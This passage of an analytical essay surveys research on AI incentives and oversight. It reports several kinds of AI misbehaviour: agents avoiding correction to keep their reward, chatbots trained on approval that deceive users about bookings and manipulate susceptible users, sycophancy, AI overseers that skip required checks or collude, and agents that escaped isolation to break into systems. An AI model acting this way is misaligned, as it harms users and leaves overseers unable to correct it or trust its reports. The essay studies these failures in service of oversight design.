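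Everitt and colleagues find such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. The agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Here a chain runs through the reward program, so the agent might gain by tampering with the program, but the diagram doesn't show whether it would.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward program. It then gains nothing by rewriting the program, because it scores the result by the old version. But suppose the current program rewards collecting rocks, and the user wants to correct it to reward diamonds. If the agent foresees that the correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, because collecting diamonds scores badly under the current program. An agent that plans as if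 no correction will ever come has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

Another remedy scores the agent by what the user would have said if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. A developer would have to estimate how the woman with the savings would have judged the advice without those months of conversation. The chatbot then gains nothing by changing her actual opinion, but it may ignore her when she has changed her mind for good reasons.

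One assumption Everitt and colleagues state for these results is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent. This is plausible for software but not for a person, because a person's new opinions change what they do next.

### When the user's preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the person's changeability into the mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues write it as

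R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action now affects both the next situation and the next θ. Two versions of the same person can therefore score the same action differently, and somebody has to decide whose score counts.

In the simplest example, Bob has two possible states of mind. An AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it leaves him alone, he goes back to his original self. Each version of Bob has an opinion about what the system should do.

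| | Score for leaving Bob alone | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob is easier to satisfy as a conspiracy theorist, because the system can then earn 100 at every step instead of 10. Suppose the system has three steps and shows him the theories every time. The original Bob judges the first step as it happens, and the converted Bob judges the other two.

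| Whose judgement counts | Total to maximise | Always leave him alone | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Sum of R_θ₀ | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each moment | Sum of R_θₜ | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | Sum of R_θ_H | 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Original Bob would be horrified by his conversion, but final Bob is delighted. If each moment's Bob judges that moment, the system first loses 100 by converting him and then recovers it. Over n steps, it scores 100n − 200 by converting him and 10n by leaving him alone, so conversion scores higher if there are at least three steps. If only the final Bob's judgment counts, conversion scores higher even with one step, by 100 to 10.

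Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the standards that favour conversion. Recommender systems count clicks as they happen, so the user at each moment judges that moment. Standard training on human ratings is closer to letting the final Bob judge, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The match is only approximate, since one short answer rarely converts anyone.

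Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem only because he started out sensible. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him in it.

The same numbers can describe a case where most people would want the opposite result. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being urged at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores being left alone at −100 and being urged at 100. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these scores can give both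 answers.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as with a system that did nothing. This protects Bob but also leaves Diana on the couch. They conclude that developers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

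### Finding the users who will approve

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training produces such influence in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other AI models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

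The experiments used four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disapproved if the chatbot admitted the error. The other two involved advice on whether to try something risky and questions about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking chatbot told users that it had bought their tickets, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The political chatbot, which had often agreed with users from the start, began agreeing with even extreme views.

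Real users would not all approve of such answers, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again. This time, only 2 per cent of users approved of encouragement when they shouldn't have. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else sound advice.

Training would produce this because a chatbot earns the most approval by treating the two groups differently. Suppose the susceptible 2 per cent approve only of encouragement and the other 98 per cent only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent. Only a chatbot that tells the groups apart and gives each what it approves of can reach 100 per cent. The company would see approval rise by two points. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of finding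 none with a susceptible user.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change, and the difference in scores disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable, because it nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

The experiment's obvious weakness is its simulated users. The researchers chose what those users would approve of and described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though they report that the result holds without such descriptions. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. Training had the same effect on larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

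### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

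OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

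Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it went with the users.

The trial with users was bound to miss this fault because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. The company overruled the expert testers, who were a more independent check.

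OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which it ignored its own experts, so its account of the decision is credible. Its account of the cause is more tentative. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI didn't report how the model would have behaved if only the thumbs ratings had been removed.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

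Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 11 leading models for advice on thousands of personal questions. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

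They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own life. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the rest got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

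In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the results were in the same direction. Making the reply's tone friendlier or more neutral didn't change how people judged the quarrel. Telling them that the reply came from an AI didn't either, although they trusted it less when they believed this. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who hadn't been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been.

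These findings support every step in the loop from flattery to approval. But the experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, because readers tended to take a neutral reply as support. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery making people stubborn rather than criticism making them sorry.

A newer experiment is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Each participant said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet compared with having no chatbot, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers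 asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive these people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery from a chatbot, discount it, and still learn something from the rest of what it says. A chatbot instructed to flatter even more brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that users considered the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than one with the usual level of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared the usual level with disapproval, and people preferred the flattery. Both results can be true if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. The topic also matters, because people have more pride at stake in their own quarrels than in dividing money with a stranger.

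Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models flattered about as much as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models flattered no more than older ones. It is encouraging that flattery isn't rising, but this is weaker evidence that companies have brought the incentive under control, because training on approval would raise flattery only to the level users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to that level.

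Other measurements are harder to interpret. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a low average flattery score across 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models. The more flattering answers also scored as less truthful, but one AI judge gave both scores at the same time, so one score may have influenced the other. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 per cent of their answers on average. It also cites evidence that measured flattery changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim.

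The tests also measure different behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes some that measure how quickly a model gives in to repeated pressure and others that measure how far it supports a user's flattering view of themselves. A model could improve on the first kind while getting worse on the second.

Models are first trained on huge amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, and later on approval. Williams and colleagues say that researchers haven't settled how much each stage contributes to the models' flattery.

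### Asking somebody other than the user

A paid rater has less reason than the user to enjoy hearing that the user is right. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model also usually has no information about the rater, so only tricks that work on raters in general can raise its reward. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat had a similar effect, because plants could no longer choose lenient ones.

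But the raters must not simply take the user's side. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel still rated the flattering reply as better, so raters asked to picture what the user would like may also reward flattery.

Outside raters can also be misled about facts. A rater who reads only the conversation can't tell that the booking failed. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid raters on factual and programming questions. Developers can show raters the record of what the booking tool did, give them more time, or use raters with more expertise, but this gets harder as the work gets longer and more technical.

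Williams and colleagues tested a version of this remedy, with an AI model as the outsider. The model removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four variants they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter let through. In the booking setting, it stopped claiming to have bought the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. Interest groups that find bribery too expensive turn to threats for much the same reason: getting their way is still rewarded.

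### Waiting for the consequences

A traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a false booking would rate it very differently at the airport. Collecting ratings later should therefore help whenever the user will eventually discover the facts. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more clicks than ordinary news at first but makes readers lose faith in the recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon won't. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

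But a delay gives the AI more time to change the person who will do the rating. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives the system that converted him 300 points. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change a person whose new preferences yield more reward on average. So although a late rating is good evidence about whether the ticket existed, it is poor evidence about whether Bob should have become a conspiracy theorist.

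Some users never learn the consequences. A man whose chatbot told him he was right about a quarrel with his brother won't find out how an apology would have gone. Waiting for ratings also slows training, and other events will have affected the ratings by the time they arrive. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues tried delayed ratings on real people, so the case for them rests mostly on theory.

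### Training on stated principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and reward it for complying, so that flattery counts as a fault even when the user enjoys it. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged flattery in April 2025, but no test required for release checked whether the model complied. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add such a test and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release even when users like the new version.

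Williams and colleagues found that giving the filter a list of principles worked no better overall than asking it to look for harm. They also mixed examples of safe behaviour from existing collections into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

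Principles also leave the hardest choices open. "Respect what the user wants" could mean what Bob wanted before the conversation or what he wants after it, and a rule that protects Bob may stop a trainer from getting Diana off the couch. Whoever applies the principles has to read the model's answers, so an answer persuasive enough to mislead a user may mislead them too.

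## AI systems that check other AI systems

AI systems now produce far more work than people can read, so developers increasingly have one AI model check another. The overseer is often a weaker model that people trust more. It may approve or block the stronger model's actions, or help set the reward used to train it.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that agency theory fits cases where one AI system checks another, if the systems' goals conflict and one knows things the other doesn't. A supervising model usually receives a finished report. It can't see everything the other model read, or the computation behind the answer. A human principal, the supervising model and the model it checks form the same three tiers as the owner, engineer and worker in Tirole's factory.

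### Whether agency theory applies

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that agency theory gives little support to the worst fears about AI. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that people will gradually lose control of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson points out that economists' models typically predict modest losses from agency problems, even though they usually treat agents as perfectly rational. If people get twice as much value from delegating to AI, they may also lose about twice as much to agency problems, which would still leave them better off. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

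These models are weakest in their assumptions. Most assume that the principal is as rational as the agent and knows every action the agent might take, though not which one it took. A factory owner who knows that workers may be careless can allow for that in a contract, but nobody can allow for a danger they haven't imagined, and some of the most serious worries about AI concern such dangers. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. The young monarch's advisers can be sent to prison, and their rivals would willingly send them there.

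Results in this field also depend heavily on details, so small losses in the usual models are poor evidence about a very different situation. The models leave out what an agent does with its gains. An agent that takes a modest rent year after year could become powerful, and the models would not include the principal's later loss of influence.

Enforcement may be less of a problem than it sounds, because training changes an AI model's behaviour directly through reward, so developers don't have to rely on a court to enforce a wage contract. Users would also abandon a system that plainly ignored its instructions. But both remedies require people to notice the failure while they can still retrain the system or switch it off, and an unreliable overseer makes failures harder to notice.

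These objections remove much of Hanson's reason for expecting small losses, though they don't show that the losses will be large. Hanson also lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily. AI workers are easy to replace, since a developer can run many copies of a model. But a worker and its overseer may coordinate easily, especially if they are copies of the same model. Researchers have yet to determine which oversight schemes best resist collusion, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

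### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, which can fail even when everyone keeps to it. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one because people can't foresee every situation, drafting terms takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the things people care about. Designers of AI rewards face similar limits, and they don't yet know how to build some goals into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

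In one of their examples, somebody pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it might mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot that earns the same reward per box has no reason to avoid the vase.

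An overseer's reward may also fail to cover everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay for test results. A bonus for results draws effort away from things the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. An AI overseer rewarded for each coding error it finds might likewise neglect faults the reward doesn't cover, and a bigger reward would make the neglect worse.

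Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. People may keep the right to switch off an AI system but lack the information to decide well when to do so. Whether the system gains by sharing that information depends partly on its reward. An AI overseer can supply the information instead, but only if its own reward favours honesty.

### What could replace a bribe

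For an AI overseer, the nearest equivalent of a side payment is whatever its training has reinforced.

If a developer rewards an overseer and a worker jointly for each task they complete, rejecting the worker's output lowers the overseer's reward too. This accidentally recreates the conflict of interest in the client-pays model, even if the worker offers the overseer nothing.

Two systems that check each other can also trade approvals. Approvals are so easy to give that the friction that protects Congress in Laffont and Tirole's model may disappear. But developers have an advantage that Congress lacked in that model, because raising an AI system's reward need not cost any money (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*). A developer could therefore offer a very large bonus for honest reports.

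If the overseer and the worker have the same unwanted aim, they don't need to exchange anything, because the overseer gains directly when the worker pursues it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some AI agents a shared goal that conflicted with their group's task. Agents sometimes wrote plans to pursue such a goal but then often chose actions that didn't serve it. Someone who reads only what AI systems write to each other can therefore overestimate the harm the systems do.

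Inducements that work on people may fail with AI overseers. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models estimate figures in a fictional company's accounts on behalf of a human auditor. When the company's finance chief called an estimate too high but gave no evidence, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. When the finance chief also hinted at a job for the auditor, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, but in only 40 when an irrelevant remark replaced the hint.

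The job on offer was for the auditor, so it did not benefit the models themselves. Two of the three models with publicly available weights also deferred to the auditor's own boss, lowering their estimates in 81 of 86 trials when the boss called the figure too high.

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, found signs of favouritism in models that had been offered nothing. They asked eight models, most of them older than Wang's, how much a company should cut from an investment. In some trials, the company was about to miss the profit target for its chief executive's bonus. The impending miss raised the recommended cut by 8.1 per cent of the budget when the model was told in its instructions that it reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3 per cent when it was told that it reported to outside auditors.

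That difference could be due to chance. But in a follow-up, the effect was 12.2 per cent when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 per cent when it went to another executive, and chance is less likely to explain that gap. An AI overseer's judgement may therefore depend on who its instructions say its boss is, even if its reward doesn't depend on who that is.

### A biased overseer that sets the reward

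Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power people should give an AI overseer that is weak and may itself be biased. Their references to an AI system's preferences need only mean that the system chooses consistently.

In a simple model, a strong AI system sets a dial. The right setting, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the strong system can see it. If the system chooses a, people lose (a − θ)². The strong system prefers θ + b and its overseer prefers θ + w, so b and w measure their biases. The overseer knows b, perhaps from reading the strong system's reasoning.

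People could limit the overseer to approving or blocking the strong system, with the dial fixed at 0.5 if it blocks. They could instead let it decide which settings to allow, or give it full control of the strong system's reward. This table applies the model's formulas to an overseer with a bias of 0.1.

| What the overseer controls | People's average loss if the strong system is unbiased (b = 0) | People's average loss if it is biased (b = 0.3) |
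|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted settings | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An overseer that controls the reward makes the strong system choose the overseer's own preference, θ + 0.1, which gives people a loss of 0.1², or 0.01. This is much better for people than what a badly biased system would choose, but worse than what an unbiased one would choose. With these numbers, people should limit the overseer to approving or blocking if the chance that the strong system is biased is below about 9 per cent. They should give it control of the reward only if that chance is above about 12 per cent.

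The top row also shows an overseer that is too lenient. It approves the biased system, which gives people a loss of 0.090, although blocking it would give them a loss of only 0.083. The overseer is biased in the same direction as the strong system, so the error adds less to the overseer's own loss than to people's.

People can do better by writing a menu of reward schedules and restricting the overseer to it. Each schedule cancels one possible bias, b̂. For an action a between 0 and 1, the schedule adds −2b̂a to the strong system's payoff, so a system with bias b acts as if its bias were b − b̂.

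Without a further safeguard, the overseer would deliberately choose the wrong schedule. If the bias were 0.3, for example, it would choose the schedule for 0.2, because it prefers to leave a bias of 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues therefore also let the strong system choose two extreme settings, such as 1.8 and −0.8, but no other settings outside the range from 0 to 1. They set the rewards so that the strong system chooses an extreme whenever its remaining bias would take it past 0 or 1.

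If the overseer leaves a bias of 0.1, the strong system will jump to 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9, which is a tenth of the time. Those jumps raise the overseer's average loss from 0.01 to 0.056. So the overseer chooses the schedule that cancels the whole bias, the strong system chooses θ, and people lose nothing.

For this to work, people only need to know how large the overseer's bias could be. But the overseer has to measure the strong system's bias correctly and dislike extreme results itself. The strong system has to know θ and respond to rewards exactly as the formula predicts. Its bias also has to be a constant shift in one direction, which is a very simple kind of misalignment. The model also leaves out any deals between the two systems.

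An overseer that underestimates the bias by 0.1 through an honest mistake sets off the same jumps. People then lose about 0.081 on average, nearly as much as if they had locked the dial at 0.5. The model also treats the strong system's work as a single choice, but Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems act over long periods, during which people may revise the rewards.

### When approval pays better than checking

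An overseer can also learn to approve work carelessly even if no one bribes it and it has no unwanted aim. In a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang devised in 2026, two AI agents each do a task and then judge the other's work, usually over ten rounds. An agent may approve the other's work only after receiving the complete record of how it was done. In one version, a limit on messages kept the agents from receiving complete records, so the rules required them to reject everything. But the pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct, so they gained by approving correct work against the rules.

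Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that agents began approving each other's work without the record in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models. If the work is correct with probability p, blind approval earns 10p on average and rejection earns 10(1 − p). In their tests, p was about 0.87, so approval earned about 8.7 and rejection about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected the work therefore learned in most rounds that its verdict had been wrong.

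An extra penalty for approving bad work does not reliably prevent blind approval. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving bad work loses a further k. If a fraction p of the work is good, approving everything scores higher on average than rejecting everything unless k is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p), which is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 196 when p is 0.99. The incentive to approve without checking grows as the worker improves.

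Rewarding an overseer for catching errors has a similar weakness. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI auditor that gains reward for each bad answer it catches and loses reward for each false alarm and each audit. If a catch adds 10 points and an audit subtracts 1, auditing raises the expected reward only when more than a tenth of the answers are bad. An auditor that responded only to this reward would stop checking a worker that was wrong 5 per cent of the time.

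Luo and colleagues instead trained agents with a reward based on evidence. An agent without the record got nothing for rejecting work and lost a point for approving it. An agent with the record gained a point for a right verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Joint approval without the record fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, and the agents did their own tasks about as well as before. Once the record arrived, they approved work as often as untrained agents, so they hadn't learned to reject everything. The training follows the rule of thumb, suggested by Chiou's model, of demanding the strongest proof for the finding the agent wants.

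### After the reward stops

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a version of the same game to test whether agents stop improperly approving each other's work when the reward for it ends. The experiment started with 45 pairs of agents, 15 from each of three models, that had already done this in two rounds. Cahyono then changed the conditions and counted how often both agents in a pair did it again.

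| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper approval cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

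Pairs that had never received a reward never improperly approved each other's work. The reward therefore started the behaviour, but the agents' memory of earlier rounds kept it going. The penalty made the payoff for rejection at least as high as the payoff for approval, but it had little effect on two of the models, even when Cahyono explained the penalty.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rotating AI overseers, much as some regulators rotate their examiners. Cahyono's results suggest that rotation isn't enough. When a new agent replaced one member of each pair and the reward stopped, the newcomer never approved work improperly, but the agent that stayed still did so in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, mutual approval soon returned in most runs, even if the newcomer was a different model.

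Cahyono made the rule possible to follow by letting the agents send complete records, and planted faulty work for them to judge. The change worked immediately. Agents that had been approving work without the record accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

### How far the experiments represent real work

The agents in this game faced a rule they couldn't satisfy without rejecting good work, and most of what they approved was correct. Cahyono calls their initial response a reasonable adaptation, and a human inspector might have responded the same way. The game therefore shows that rewards can teach AI overseers to skip a required check, but it doesn't show that they will knowingly approve bad work.

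Cahyono also selected pairs that had begun approving improperly within ten rounds, which may exaggerate how persistent the behaviour is. The agents kept a full transcript of every round, and systems that store only summaries may behave differently. Wang's models received a single message pressuring them about a fictional client, whereas a real client can keep up the pressure for months.

Other features of the game are common in real work. AI agents that review each other's code may work together for a long time, remember earlier feedback and usually find that the other agent was right. Impossible tasks also occur outside experiments on collusion. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test worked together to break into another company's systems, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Luo and colleagues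 cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that found the agents had been trying to get credit for tasks that couldn't be solved. One incident can't show how often this happens.

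## AI companies, their evaluators and their boards

Anyone investigating an incident like that needs records that only the AI company holds. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with much the same access as employees. No law required this, so each company picked its own evaluators and negotiated the terms.

### What an AI company can withhold

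An AI company can stop paying an evaluator, just as a client can drop an auditor. The company also controls the unreleased models, the computing power needed to test them and the time allowed for the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators may hold back damaging findings because they want access to the next model. The warning is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives rather than on an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

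Access matters more than fees to METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents. METR says on its website that it runs on donations, and on its fundraising page that it does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. It had not accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations when its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, appealed for money in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

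METR would therefore lose no fee if a company stopped working with it. But AI companies give METR access to their models, as well as tokens, the units in which they measure and sell a model's use. Without these, METR couldn't do much of the work its donors pay for.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but relied on others for computing power, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition, under which evaluators are independent only if they can keep testing without a provider's approval. A clearer example is a 2025 international exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote tests on fraud and translated data. The published record doesn't show them running any of the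 models, so it's unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone.

An evaluator's staff may also have personal reasons to stay on good terms with a company. METR recruits people who might otherwise work for AI companies, so those companies can easily offer its staff jobs. Many other experts own shares in an AI company, and former employees may be unable to sell theirs quickly if the company is private. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic, which could withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's control over access is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

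Other critics suspect evaluators of being too harsh on AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who might be lenient because of friendships with a company's staff might also be harsh because of a conviction that AI is dangerous.

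### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It also promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

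Redactions do less harm when the evaluator can see what the company removed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted version, then judged the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by writing a harsh report, as Arthur Andersen could have lost its consulting work for Enron.

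OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

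Under these terms, OpenAI can keep a damaging fact out of the report, but Apollo can tell readers that something is missing. How well this disclosure protects the public depends on whether readers treat the omission as a warning.

The other agreements give the evaluators different amounts of freedom. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the hope of such an offer could influence any evaluator whose owners want to sell.

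Selling products to AI companies could create a similar conflict of interest. Apollo's website advertises a monitoring product called Watcher. If the companies Apollo evaluates bought it, Apollo would have an incentive to protect those sales as well as its access.

Evaluators have a good reason to accept imperfect terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the July incident at OpenAI, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside the company get better information, but they also have more to lose if the company asks them to leave.

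### Disclosing the payment or removing it

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and several other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, as summarised by Adan and colleagues, requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they control their own methods and how they present the results. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

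*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, recommends further measures: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient evaluator.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies neither choose nor pay the organisations that verify their systems. These independent verification organisations are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

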